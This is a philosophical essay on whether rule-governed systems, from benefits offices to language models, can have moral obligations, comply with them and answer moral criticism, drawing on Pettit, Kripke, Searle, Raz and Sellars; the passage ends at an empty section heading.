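# Can a Rule-Governed System Comply with Moral Obligations and Answer Moral Criticism?

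## The question and the terms it uses

Philosophers who study moral responsibility ask what someone must be like before others can properly praise them, blame them or demand an explanation from them. Nearly all of that work is about individual people. But offices, companies and computer programs also refuse people money, sell them things and give them advice, and many of them work by applying rules to inputs to produce outputs. The question is whether such a system could belong to the moral community, meaning those who may make moral demands on one another and hold one another to them. To belong, it would have to be capable of having obligations and of answering when someone accuses it of a wrong.

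Suppose a benefits office handles claims from people who have lost their jobs. It checks each claim form against its rules, then sends a letter granting or refusing the claim. One rule requires the form to arrive within 28 days of the last day of work. A woman's form arrives on day 40 because she spent most of the month in hospital. The office refuses her claim, and she writes back, "You wronged me."

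What happens to her letter depends on the kind of office it is, and three versions are worth having.

Office A works only from a fixed rule book, which no letter can change. It handles her complaint like any other incoming mail. If the rule book has an entry for complaints, she gets the standard letter quoting the 28-day rule. Otherwise, she gets no reply.

Office B has the same rule book and also a written procedure for changing it after complaints. Her letter, perhaps together with others like it, triggers a review of the deadline, which may lead to a new rule that gives people with a hospital certificate 90 days. Later claimants in her position would be paid under that rule, though she herself may not be.

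Office C is a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. It responds to her complaint with fluent moral prose that nobody at the office wrote. The reply contains an apology, an admission that the deadline was never meant to catch people in hospital, some remarks on why equal treatment matters, and a promise to do better.

All three are rule-governed input-output systems, in which rules determine the output from the input and whatever the system has stored. Office C is a slightly awkward fit because its rules fix only the odds of each next word or piece of a word, and a random draw then picks one. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) still classes such programs as "probabilistic input-output mechanisms". Systems like Office A already exist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*,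 decisions about student loans, speeding tickets and tax returns are now almost entirely automated. A speed camera cannot let a driver off with a warning, as an official once could, and the discretion has moved to the managers and computer experts who turn the policy into an algorithm.

The claimant's accusation raises three questions. One is whether the office can have obligations and meet them. "Meet" can mean either conform or comply. Conforming to an obligation is doing what it requires, for whatever reason or for none, whereas complying is doing it because the obligation requires it, or because of the reasons behind it. If the rule book had happened to allow 90 days for hospital patients, office A would have conformed to a duty to treat sick people fairly, but that would not settle whether it had complied with the duty.

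Another question is whether the office is exempt from moral demands altogether. An exemption is a fact about the doer that makes blame inappropriate in general, whereas an excuse is a fact about one act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* credits this widely used pair of terms to the philosopher Gary Watson. A clerk who turned the woman down because the post room had lost her hospital certificate has an excuse, but she can still expect better of the clerk next time. A two-year-old who scribbled on her form is exempt.

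Another question is whether the office can answer her. Her letter is a moral challenge, which is a demand that someone justify what they did, admit it or put it right. Office A sends a standard letter and office C sends a much better-written reply, but a reply does not necessarily answer the challenge.

These questions can have different answers. Someone might think that a food company owes its customers safe food, but that only its directors, as individuals, can answer for selling them toxic food.

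### Agents, moral agents and patients

We should not conclude that the office acts just because ordinary English lets us say it "refused" the woman. The philosopher Philip Pettit offers a more careful test in *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation*. He imagines a robot six inches high, with wheels, two little arms and eyes on stems, on a table with half a dozen bottles. When a bottle is lying on its side, the robot rolls over to it and sets it upright. When all the bottles are standing, it does nothing. It goes wrong in the dark, or if someone puts down a photograph of a fallen bottle, or if a bottle lies so near the edge that lifting it knocks it off the table, but in those cases the conditions are unfavorable.

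For Pettit this is enough to make the robot an agent. It represents its surroundings, since it reacts to fallen bottles and leaves standing ones alone. Its purpose is to get bottles upright, and in normal conditions it acts on its representations to achieve that purpose. This is a thin sense of agency that does not depend on what the agent is made of or whether it feels anything, so birds, cats and dogs also count as agents, though trees do not.

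Pettit thinks companies and other organised bodies also pass, though this is contested. It is not even obvious how to apply the test to office A. The office reacts reliably to forms, but it is unclear whether it has a purpose, such as supporting people who have lost their jobs, or only a procedure that other people set up for that purpose.

A moral agent is an agent that can also recognise moral reasons, act on them and be responsible for what it does. The bottle robot is not a moral agent. Suppose that one of the bottles is a feeding bottle, and a baby is lying on the table drinking from it. The robot takes the bottle and stands it on its base, and by its own standard it has succeeded. The baby's hunger is a reason to leave the bottle where it was, but nothing inside the robot represents hunger, or anybody's claim to anything, so reasons of that kind cannot affect what it does. An engineer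 could improve the robot's behaviour by adding a rule about bottles in the hands of babies. Much of the disagreement among philosophers is about whether such a rule would bring the robot any closer to recognising the reason.

Agency in the thin sense can exist without moral agency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites animals and very young children as agents whom people generally take to lack the powers that responsibility requires. A dog, for example, wants things, notices things and goes after what it wants, but few people think that it does wrong.

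A moral patient is someone or something to whom agents can owe something, and whom they can therefore wrong. Some writers use "patient" more broadly, for whoever or whatever an action affects, but the narrower sense is more useful. A baby is a moral patient but not yet a moral agent, while the claimant is both. When she writes "You wronged me", she treats herself as the patient and the office as the agent, but this does not commit her to the view that anyone could wrong the office. Whether a person who lies on the form wrongs the office itself, or only the taxpayers who fund it, is a separate question.

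Some organised systems are non-agential, meaning that they produce effects without being agents even in the thin sense. People say that the market "thinks" bank shares are overvalued and "corrects" the price, but Pettit treats this as a figure of speech because a market has no decision-making structure that forms a view and acts on it. Someone could reasonably classify office A as non-agential, like the market and unlike the dog. Office A might still be morally responsible, since Dempsey (2013), in *Corporations and Non‐Agential Moral Responsibility*, argues that a non-agential system can bear moral responsibility if moral agents created it.

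### Senses of "responsible"

The word "responsible" causes more confusion than "agent" does. Sometimes it means only that someone has an obligation, as in the claim that the United States has a moral responsibility to assist Ukraine. It can also mean only that something caused an outcome, as when we say a hurricane is responsible for the damage to a neighbourhood without holding it morally accountable.

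Besides the hurricane, Pettit considers a dog owner who scolds the dog for a wet patch on the carpet. The owner is doing more than naming a cause, because scolding is a way to train the dog. Treating another adult this way would be strange. It might work only as long as the other person did not notice, since people tend to resent and resist conditioning when they see it. By contrast, one can hold a person responsible openly, by appealing to reasons the person can weigh.

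If the claimant means her letter literally, she is treating the office as something that owes her a reason. She could instead regard the refusal as bad luck, like a storm, or regard the office as a device that needs adjusting. In the latter case, she would complain because enough complaints tend to shift a rule, which would be a sensible plan with office B.

Philosophers divide even this last kind, moral responsibility, into several senses. Watson distinguished two in 1996, in a reply to Susan Wolf, and David Shoemaker later added a third.

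Attributability concerns whether an act shows something about who the doer is. If a clerk despises sick people and so leaves their forms at the bottom of the tray, his act shows what he values, regardless of how anyone responds to it.

Accountability concerns whether others may demand certain conduct of an agent and respond adversely when they do not get it. Because blame can hurt, accountability raises questions of fairness. Watson allows that it may be unfair to hold someone fully accountable if their upbringing made decency overwhelmingly difficult, even if they acted from values that are truly their own.

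Answerability concerns the judgment behind an act. An agent is answerable if others can legitimately demand its reasons and it can give them.

The division into three senses of responsibility comes from Shoemaker's *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011). On his view, each sense tracks a different quality in the doer: attributability tracks character, accountability tracks regard for others, and answerability tracks judgment. A Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Responsibility from the Margins*, the book in which he developed the theory, explains that a person can be responsible in one sense and not in another, since a doer may have one of these qualities and lack another. This matters for the offices because a thing could be able to give reasons on request even though nobody can fairly blame it, or the reverse.

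Smith (2012) rejects the division and defends a single unified account in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, a reply to Shoemaker that reuses his title. She and some others also use "answerability" for something much closer to attributability, so two authors who both call a company "answerable" may mean different things.

Reactive attitudes are responses such as resentment, indignation, gratitude and guilt, by which people hold others and themselves to demands. The term comes from P. F. Strawson's 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment". The claimant's resentment of the refusal is an example. If the office is the wrong sort of thing to resent, she has made an understandable mistake.

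### Who has asked, and about what

Lawyers and theologians were the first to consider the question for organisations. In a document of 1246 addressed to the University of Paris, Pope Innocent IV described the corporate body as a *persona ficta*, a fabricated person. According to Pettit, Innocent concluded that such a body could not be excommunicated because it had no soul, while the lawyers concluded that it could still suffer ordinary penalties.

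The modern philosophical debate dates from about 1970. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility*, Joel Feinberg set out four ways that year in which a group might bear liability. The last and most disputed was through a fault of the group that is not divided among its members. In the same year, Virginia Held asked whether a few strangers who find an injured man and fail to organise to help him can be responsible as a group. Peter French then distinguished loose crowds, whose responsibility falls on the individuals in them, from organisations with procedures for making decisions, which he thought could bear responsibility themselves. A benefits office is an organisation of this kind. In 2015, executives of a Mitsubishi company apologised to James T. Murphy for his treatment as a prisoner of war in its copper mines. In *Corporations, Moral Agency,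 and Reactive Attitudes*, LeBar (2019) considers what the episode implies for the claim that corporations can be members of the moral community in their own right.

William Bechtel and Daniel Dennett wrote early papers on computers and moral agency in 1985 and 1997, but the debate grew in the 2000s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed in 2004 to count some programs as moral agents that are accountable but not responsible, much as people correct a dog without thinking it guilty. This use of "moral agent" is far looser than the one given above. John Sullins argued in 2006 that a robot could be a full moral agent if it did a human nurse's work on its own and understood the duties of the role. Deborah Johnson denied in the same year that computers are moral agents, although she counted them as part of the moral world. James Moor, also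 in 2006, proposed a scale. The lowest level includes cash machines, whose designers built their concern for security into them. Programs that use an ethical theory to work out what to do rank higher, and the top level is for "full ethical agents", which can make ethical judgments and justify them. Moor thought that no computer had reached the top level and that whether one ever could was an empirical question.

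Several theorists have tried to apply the debate about corporate responsibility directly to machines. Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, argue that corporations and machines differ too much for corporate responsibility to serve as a model.

Language models have revived the question because they produce the same sentences people use to excuse and justify themselves. Porter (2024) explores whether such systems can have the functional capacities of moral agency. Keshet concludes that they are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility, even though people can judge their output by moral standards. *Meta-Reflection, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* sorts cases by whether a system is committed to a norm. It classifies breaking a norm without such a commitment as incompetence, for which the system is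 not morally accountable. The puzzle in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* is closest to office C. Asserting or promising something normally means taking on a commitment to somebody, and the paper finds no human being on whom the commitments in a chatbot's output can properly fall. It concludes that either chatbots do not really speak or the notion of responsibility has to become broader.

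## What it means to be governed by rules

The three benefits offices are all rule-governed, but people use that phrase for at least four different things, and an argument about one often fails when applied to another.

Kepler's laws describe how a planet moves, but the planet does not contain the laws or look them up. If it strayed from its predicted path, astronomers would search for an unseen body pulling on it or revise the laws, rather than conclude that the planet had made a mistake.

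Office A contains the rules that govern it. Somebody wrote "28 days" in the rule book, and that entry affects each claim. If a manager changed it to 90, the woman who had been in hospital would get her money. If the office refuses a form that arrived on day 20, an engineer can search the rules for the faulty one.

Office C has no such entry. Its language model is a neural network, which consists mainly of a huge set of numbers called weights. Programmers write the arithmetic that combines the weights with the incoming text. Nobody writes the weights themselves; a training procedure, which programmers also write, adjusts them little by little so that the network gets better at predicting text. If the model tends to apologise to people who mention a hospital, it picked up that habit in training, and its developers would probably have to train it further to remove it. Office C does run on stored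 rules, but they are rules for arithmetic, and none of them is about hospitals or apologies.

A conscientious clerk follows the deadline in yet another way. She means to count 28 days, and when a colleague points out that she started from the wrong date, she admits the mistake and changes her decision. She treats the rule as a norm, a standard that her own conduct can fail to meet.

Obligations are norms, so a system that complies with them must be able to follow a norm, as the clerk does. It is surprisingly hard to say what following a norm requires.

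### Wittgenstein's pupil and Kripke's machine

Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) describes a pupil learning to continue number series. After he has passed tests with numbers up to 1000, his teacher asks him to keep adding 2 beyond 1000, and he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, the pupil is baffled, because he thinks he went on in the same way. Perhaps he took the instruction to mean that the step should grow by 2 at every thousand, so that he would add 4 after reaching 1000 and 6 after reaching 2000. The teacher can explain again, but only with more words and examples, which the pupil can also take in an unexpected way.

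The office's deadline has the same problem. A form must arrive within 28 days of the last day of work, but the rule doesn't specify whether that last day counts as day 1. The managers could add a rule that counting starts the next day. If someone then delivers a form at 11 p.m. on the final day, they need another rule about opening hours. Somebody has to apply each added rule too. If applying a rule always required another rule to interpret it, nobody could ever start. Worse, a determined interpreter could make any conduct fit the rule or conflict with it, so there would be no difference between following the rule and breaking it.

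Wittgenstein concludes that "there is a way of grasping a rule which is not an interpretation", and that people show this grasp in what they call obeying a rule, or going against it, in actual cases. A walker follows a signpost because she has learned to react to signposts in a certain way, and because there is an established custom of using them.

Engineers who want machines to follow the laws of war face a practical version of the difficulty. Schieman argues in *LAWS and the Law* that following abstract rules takes far more than people may realise. There are many kinds of rules, their terms vary in meaning, and applying them requires what Schieman calls global reasoning.

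Saul Kripke turned Wittgenstein's puzzle into a challenge in a book of 1982. Suppose a woman has only ever added numbers smaller than 57, and someone now asks her for 68 + 57. She answers 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have answered 5, because by "plus" she has always meant a different function, "quus". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* gives the definition, with ⊕ standing for quus:

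x ⊕ y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
x ⊕ y = 5, otherwise

The sceptic's suggestion is mad, but every sum she has done fits both plus and quus, so her past answers cannot refute it. A general instruction she once memorised cannot refute it either, since the sceptic will reinterpret its words as well. She might appeal to her dispositions and insist that she was always ready to answer 125 if asked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) gives two objections to this. First, some numbers are too big for her to add, so she has no disposition to give their sum, and the sceptic can define a new quus that differs from plus only for those numbers. Second, her dispositions settle only what she would answer, whereas on Kripke's view what she means settles what she ought to answer.

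Burgess (2016), in *Kripke on Functionalism*, draws on a 1984 lecture to explain why Kripke thought it would not help her to say that she works like a calculating machine whose gears embody the right function. A real machine has limited memory and will eventually slip or break, so what it actually does never matches a function such as multiplication for every pair of numbers. Appealing to what the machine would do if it were not malfunctioning does not solve the problem, because a thing malfunctions only if it fails to do what it is supposed to do, and physics has no notion of "supposed to".

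A calculator with a worn gear might print 0 for one particular multiplication. It is then a faulty multiplying machine, but it is also a perfectly good machine for computing a slightly different function, whose value at that point is 0. Its physical state is the same under either description. People rarely notice the difficulty because calculators have designers, whose intentions settle which function the machine is for. If the same object had fallen from the sky, its physics alone would not determine whether it was malfunctioning.

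Edward Stabler's 1987 reply, *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, argues that the usual account of how physical systems compute functions survives the objection without becoming circular. Burgess raises another possible answer, based on David Lewis's work, though he finds it incredible. Some functions may mark more natural divisions in reality than others, so that multiplication would be favored over contrived alternatives whatever anyone intended.

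Philosophers of computing also disagree about what kinds of mistake a machine can make. Tucker (2018) treats miscomputation as a special kind of malfunction, different from a broken battery. Dewhurst (2020), in *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation*, recognises only hardware problems and programming errors. If Dewhurst is right, whenever office A's computer goes wrong, either a part has failed or a person has written the wrong rule, and there is no separate mistake in the computation itself.

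None of this directly favours human beings over machines. No human being designed the brain, so if physics cannot settle which function a calculator computes, it cannot settle which one a brain computes either. Kripke found a social solution in Wittgenstein, in which members of a community may say that someone means plus if her answers agree with theirs in enough cases. An ordinary calculator would pass that test, so agreement in answers can hardly be all that the clerk has. She also notices some of her wrong answers and takes them back, whereas a calculator's wrong answers have to be noticed by its users.

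### Whether a code could capture moral judgment

Even a machine that followed its rules perfectly might have the wrong kind of thing to follow. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser developed this objection in 2015 in a paper about autonomous weapons. John Danaher's *Should we stop killer robots* (2015) puts it in three steps, which apply as well to a benefits office:

1. A machine can exercise moral judgment only if moral judgment is codifiable, meaning that someone could reduce it to a complete list of principles.
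2. Moral judgment is not codifiable.
3. So machines cannot exercise moral judgment.

John McDowell's 1979 essay "Virtue and Reason" makes the best-known argument that moral judgment cannot be codified. McDowell thinks that a kind person has a reliable sensitivity to what each situation requires. If she tried to write that sensitivity down as a code, however subtle, she would sooner or later meet a case where "a mechanical application of the rules" gave an answer that seemed wrong to her. McDowell uses Wittgenstein to challenge the common assumption that someone who judges consistently must have a formula behind her judgments. If even "add 2" depends on a trained sense of how to go on, the lack of a formula for kindness does not make the kind person's judgments arbitrary.

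Office B makes the claim plausible. Its reviewers give 90 days to people with a hospital certificate. The next late form comes from a man who was nursing his dying wife at home and has no certificate. Another comes from someone who spent one afternoon in hospital and wants the full 90 days. The reviewers can amend the rule for both of them, but more letters will arrive with cases they did not anticipate.

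This argument supports the modest claim that no list of rules that people could write and use would get every case right. It does not show that right answers follow no pattern. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued in 2000 that there must be a pattern, because people learn moral words from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases. Some critics also caricature moral rules. *Virtues and rules* calls the attack on "algorithmic" rules one of the best-known rhetorical tropes in contemporary philosophy. Many people who believe in moral rules think that a rule such as "keep your promises" states one consideration, which others can outweigh. But this view helps Purves and his colleagues more than it hurts them, because someone still has to weigh the considerations. As they point out, even defenders of moral principles often think that using them takes judgment.

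The claim about machines is much weaker. Danaher notes that Purves, Jenkins and Strawser spend little time on it, apparently because they find it obvious that programmers build machines out of step-by-step instructions. They cite Hubert Dreyfus, who held that no list of instructions could reproduce the tacit knowledge behind human decisions. Danaher objects that nobody has to write down a machine's principles, because a programmer can have the machine infer them from a large set of sample cases, or might one day copy the workings of a human brain.

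Learned systems make the objection hard to reject. Nobody can write out a complete set of rules for telling a dog from a wolf in a photograph, yet networks learn to do it from examples. The instructions in such a network concern arithmetic, whereas the principles that McDowell thinks nobody can complete concern kindness, need and fairness. Exactly specified arithmetic can produce an ability whose principles nobody can state, so the fact that machines only follow rules does not show that they lack such an ability. Purves and his colleagues say that their claims, if correct, hold "in every possible world where there are minds and morality", but that is far more than they can support for the step from programmed arithmetic to codified morality.

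A more recent objection applies even to machines that learn. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, argue that learned systems still work within "the rigid boundaries of pre-programmed objectives", whereas even a bacterium adjusts to its surroundings in pursuit of its own survival. Developers do choose the training objective, but an objective such as predicting text does not specify what the trained network will do with the widower's form. Similarly, natural selection favoured human ancestors who left descendants, but it does not follow that the clerk decides claims by applying a rule about descendants. The objection is more about whether a machine's aims are its own than about whether its judgments come from a code. Formosa and colleagues also allow that future systems might achieve a limited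 form of moral agency, even without consciousness.

A network trained on thousands of human moral verdicts may produce similar verdicts without judging anything, so learned systems do not show that machines have moral judgment. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser leave open what judgment requires besides principles, and mention consciousness and practical wisdom among the candidates. Anyone who excludes machines on one of these grounds needs a separate argument for doing so.

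### Levels of description

A brain is also an input-output system. Light and sound reach the senses, cells pass signals to one another according to physical laws, and muscles move. If office C cannot judge because it only turns inputs into outputs under rules, then the clerk cannot judge either.

Burgess's example of two adding machines helps explain why this description reveals so little. Both machines carry a one at a certain point in a sum, the mechanical adder by turning a gear and the electronic adder by sending a pulse. An engineer could give a complete account of the gears without mentioning carrying, but the machine would still be carrying a one. Similarly, a complete account of the clerk's brain cells would describe charged particles crossing membranes without mentioning hospitals or fairness, but she may still have taken the hospital stay into account.

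Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders built their case for counting some programs as moral agents on this idea. According to Behdadi and Munthe's *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency* (2020), Floridi and Sanders think that whether something is a moral agent depends on the "level of abstraction" at which one describes it. A description close to that of an adult human, including beliefs and conscious states, will exclude programs. At the higher level they prefer, a moral agent must interact with its surroundings, be able to change itself without an immediate outside cause, and adapt how it changes in light of its interactions. Office A fails because no letter can change its rule book. Office B has a better chance because complaints lead it to revise its own rules, though it is debatable whether it ever changes itself without a letter to prompt it.

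This goes well beyond the point about gears and brain cells, which removes a bad reason for excluding machines but does not show that a description in terms of reasons is true of any particular machine. Very different things look alike when described at a high enough level. Deborah Johnson, whom Behdadi and Munthe present as the main opponent, insists that an agent's behaviour must come from its own beliefs and desires, which on her view computers lack. Floridi and Sanders answer that we cannot observe such states directly in other people either, and that we go by what people do. Much therefore depends on whether two systems that do the same things could still differ in a way that matters.

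### Block's table and Searle's room

Ned Block described such a case in 1981. Programmers write down every sensible conversation of a certain length and store them in a machine. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with that remark and prints the next line. When the person replies, it finds a conversation that begins with all three lines and prints the fourth. An office built this way could correspond thoughtfully with the claimant about illness and equal treatment. But it only looks up the next line, and Block thought such a machine no more intelligent than a toaster. Any intelligence in its letters belongs to the programmers. He concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its responses as well as on what they are.

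The usual reply is that nobody could build the machine. If the claimant could choose among 1,000 different letters at each turn, thirty turns would give 1,000³⁰, or 10⁹⁰, possible sequences, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block accepted that the machine was physically impossible but said his point was about what we mean by "intelligent". Some critics still hold that a machine that could cope with anything we wrote to it would be intelligent, whatever we found inside.

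The size of the table also matters because a real system that copes with long, open-ended correspondence cannot be storing all of it. Even a trillion weights would be far too few, so office C must exploit patterns in language and in what people write about. Block's example therefore doesn't apply to office C, but this doesn't show that office C processes information in the right way. Block never meant to exclude computers as such.

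John Searle's Chinese Room argument of 1980 is aimed at computer programs in general, or at least at the idea that running one could be enough for understanding. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book in English. People pass in slips of paper with Chinese characters on them, and he follows the rules to match the characters by shape and pass other characters out. To Chinese readers outside, his answers look like a native speaker's, yet he understands none of them. Searle argues that a computer running the same program has nothing the man lacks, so it does not understand Chinese either. Keshet applies this argument to language models. The room also resembles an office, and John Ladd had already compared formal organisations to machines in 1970.

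Most critics answer that the man is only one part of a system, and that the whole system of man, rule book and notes may understand Chinese even though he does not. Searle responds that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not understand a word of Chinese. Defenders of the reply answer that a brain cell does not understand Chinese either, and that what the man would tell us in English need not reveal everything that goes on in him. This is the levels-of-description reply again, and the thought experiment does not refute it.

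Other critics propose changing the machine. Some would put the program in a robot with cameras and arms, so that its symbols are connected to things in the world. Searle objects that the camera signals would reach the man as more symbols. Others suggest a program that simulates the brain of a Chinese speaker cell by cell. Searle thinks this would copy the pattern of the brain's activity but not its power to cause understanding, just as a simulated storm doesn't get anyone wet. He accepts that brains are machines, and that an artificial machine with the same causal powers could think. But he doesn't say how to tell which powers those are, so it is hard to apply his conclusion to any particular machine. His argument is better as a warning against inferring understanding from good answers than as a proof that a machine lacks understanding.

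### What a rule book excludes

Because its rule book is fixed, Office A can respond only to the features that its rules list. A stay in hospital is not one of them, so it cannot affect the claim, however good a reason it is. This limit comes from the fixed rules, whatever the system is made of. If a human clerk had orders to apply the book and nothing else, a hospital stay would not affect her decisions for as long as she obeyed, although she could see the unfairness and stop obeying.

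Office B can start taking hospital stays into account if its review procedure allows them to count. If people carry out the review, the judgment may be theirs. If the procedure is another fixed list, the review has the same limit as the deadline.

Office C does not have this limit, because nearly anything in a letter can affect its reply. It is unclear whether a hospital stay affects the reply because it is a reason for leniency or only because the phrase often occurs near apologies. A first test would be to send a letter from a man who went into hospital on day 35, a week after the deadline. If the office still apologised for overlooking his illness, it would probably be reacting to the word "hospital".

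## Complying with an obligation and merely matching it

If its rule book had been fairer, office A would have paid the claimant and so conformed to any duty it had to her. Philosophers have long distinguished conforming to a duty from complying with it, and it is harder to say whether office A could ever comply.

In his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price, even a child, because a reputation for honesty is good for business. Kant says that the shopkeeper acts in accordance with duty but not from duty, and that his honesty therefore has no moral worth. Kant does not accuse him of cheating anyone, since even the child pays a fair price.

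The legal philosopher Joseph Raz applied the terms "conform" and "comply" to reasons of every kind, not only to obligations. In *The Methods of Normativity*, Hass (2017) gives the example of a driver who stops at a red light only because a passenger asks. The driver conforms to the traffic law but complies with the passenger's wish. Raz thought mere conformity is usually enough. He compared reasons that require only conformity to a Michelin guide. Visitors to Paris may use the guide, but they do nothing wrong if they find a good restaurant without it.

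Obligations seem to demand more than this. Raz analysed many of them as a reason to do something combined with an exclusionary reason, which is a reason not to act on certain other considerations. Heuer (2023), in *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons*, imagines someone who has promised to meet a friend for lunch and then hears that a neighbour is giving a delicious brunch. The brunch is still a good reason to skip the lunch, but the promise rules out acting on that reason. The promise does not exclude every reason, since an elderly relative's urgent need for help can justify missing the lunch.

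Readers of Raz disagree about whether such obligations require compliance. Hass thinks Raz's mandatory rules must require it, because otherwise they would merely state reasons people already had. Heuer thinks the exclusion only limits the reasons for which someone may break the promise. Someone who turns up purely because lunch will be fun has still kept the promise. Heuer's view is closer to how people treat promises. The friend might be a little hurt to learn why the person came, but could hardly complain that the promise was broken.

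Some obligations do cover motives. Heuer discusses a parent who promises to choose a school based only on the child's interests, ignoring the fees and the journey. A parent who picked a school because it was cheap would break this promise, even if it was also the best school. Officials have duties of this kind too. A clerk who refuses a late form because she dislikes the claimant's accent wrongs him, even if she would have refused it anyway because of the deadline.

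### What ought to be and what someone ought to do

Standards can also apply to things that know nothing about them. Wilfrid Sellars (1969) used the example of a clock that ought to strike on the quarter hour in *Language as thought and as communication*. Giromini (2023) explains in *Deberes de ser* that the clock can meet this standard without any concept of striking or quarter hours. Sellars called such a standard an "ought-to-be" because it specifies the state something should be in.

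An "ought-to-do", by contrast, tells someone how to act in certain circumstances. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Wilfrid Sellars*, obeying one in the full sense requires knowing the rule, recognizing that the circumstances call for it, and being motivated to act on it.

Sellars thought that every ought-to-be creates an ought-to-do for somebody. For example, a dog ought to come when its owner calls. The dog cannot reason about this standard, but its owner can reason that the dog will come only if trained, and so the owner ought to train it. If the dog runs off, the criticism goes to the owner. Giromini adds that when a clock fails to strike, we can judge that something is wrong with the clock itself, which is different from judging the clockmaker.

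Ought-to-bes also apply to people. One of Sellars's examples is that a person ought to feel sympathy for the bereaved. People can't simply decide to feel sympathy, but unlike clocks, they can work on their own reactions, so the person who ought to feel sympathy is also the one with a duty to bring it about.

We can also read the claimant's complaint another way. "The office ought to pay people who were in hospital" may mean only that it ought to be the case that the office pays them, in which case the managers ought to change the rule book. On this reading, the refusal is a real fault in the office and the managers have a duty to fix it, but the office has no more of an obligation than the clock has. Most of the claimant's complaint still stands, but she should have addressed it to the managers.

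### The argument that a rule-governed system has no obligations

The main argument for treating the office like the clock has three premises:

1. Only something that can comply with obligations can have them.
2. Complying with an obligation means acting on it, or on the reasons behind it, as a reason.
3. A rule-governed input-output system cannot act on anything as a reason.
4. So a rule-governed input-output system has no obligations.

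Heuer's view of promises suggests an objection to premise 1. If most obligations require only conformity, it is not obvious why something should need the ability to comply in order to have them. But premise 1 requires only that the ability be there, which is consistent with people not needing to use it every time. Heuer uses Raz's account of reasons, on which someone has a reason to do something only if they could do it for that reason. The person who went to lunch for fun meets this condition, since they could have gone because of the promise, but the clock does not, since it could not have struck because it ought to.

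There may be exceptions to Raz's condition. In an example from the philosopher Mark Schroeder, a man loves surprise parties, and his friends are waiting in the next room to give him one. This is a reason for him to go in, but he can't go in for that reason, since knowing about the party would spoil it. So perhaps people can have a reason they are unable to act on. But the man can still act on many other reasons, so the example does not show that something unable to act on any reason could have obligations.

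Premise 1 also has some independent support. *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* argues against Raz that an authority's orders exclude other reasons only because genuine authority makes people accountable for complying. If obligations work this way, it makes little sense to place one on something that could never accept the demand.

Other support comes from constitutivism, the view that moral requirements follow from what it is to be an agent. *Which Moral Requirements Does Constitutivism Support?* (Davis 2016) sets out Michael Smith's version. Smith thinks the concept of an agent sets the standard for a good agent, just as the concept of a toaster sets the standard for a good toaster. A good agent, on his view, is good at knowing the world and at getting what it ultimately wants. These abilities can conflict. A man who wants to believe he is healthy, whatever the evidence, can get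 what he wants only by damaging his ability to know the world. Smith concludes that an ideal agent would also want not to interfere with its own thinking, now or in the future. He then argues that it would be arbitrary for the agent to limit this concern to itself, so all agents have reason not to interfere with one another's rational capacities and to help one another have them.

If Smith is right, obligations come with being an agent, which explains why a toaster can be a bad toaster without failing in a duty. The step from oneself to others is controversial, as Davis acknowledges. The argument also requires a richer kind of agent than Pettit's bottle robot, which surely has no duty to help others think clearly. Smith has in mind agents that can believe things for reasons. Because such agents already have much of the ability in question, his argument is less useful as a defence of premise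 1.

The difficulty with premise 2 is saying what acting on an obligation "as a reason" involves. On a strict reading, a person must act on the obligation alone. Hass argues that this is impossible, because people cannot separate one set of reasons from all their others and act only on that set. The argument draws partly on neuroscience and partly on the arts. For example, someone who judged Rudyard Kipling's "The White Man's Burden" purely on its metre and imagery, ignoring its treatment of colonialism, would have failed to understand the poem. If complying requires people to isolate their reasons in this way, then human beings cannot comply either, and premises 1 and 2 would imply that nobody has any obligations.

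A looser reading is more plausible. A clerk complies when she pays a claimant because the money is due to him, even if she also wants to keep her job and never thinks the word "duty". It matters that she would not have paid him if the money had not been due. But this standard is mostly about what makes a difference to her decisions, and a machine might be able to meet it. Anyone who uses the argument therefore needs an account of complying that includes people but excludes machines.

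In *Artificial Moral Agency*, Gudmunsen (2023) directly challenges Premise 3, using an imagined "Moral Decision Machine" to argue that an artificial system could in principle respond to moral reasons. Gudmunsen does not think this would make the machine a moral agent, because it relies on others for its moral views and because systems that people design generally lack the autonomy that responsibility requires. Gudmunsen thinks artificial moral agents are more likely to come from an evolutionary process than from ordinary design.

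A system's reliance on others counts less against its complying with an obligation than against its being responsible. Suppose a new clerk trusts an experienced colleague to tell her which claimants should get money. She pays them because the money is due to them, although she could not explain why it is due. She is acting on the obligation without understanding the reasons for it, which is enough for premise 2. A machine that relied on its designers would be in her position only if it had some grasp that the money was due, beyond having an instruction to pay it. Philosophers disagree about whether such a grasp would require consciousness, and Kendy Hess has argued that Kantian agents without consciousness are possible.

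Premise 3 looks right for office A, which contains only the entries in its book. But it is much too strong as a claim about everything that turns inputs into outputs according to rules, a category that on some descriptions includes the human brain.

### Whether only agents can have duties

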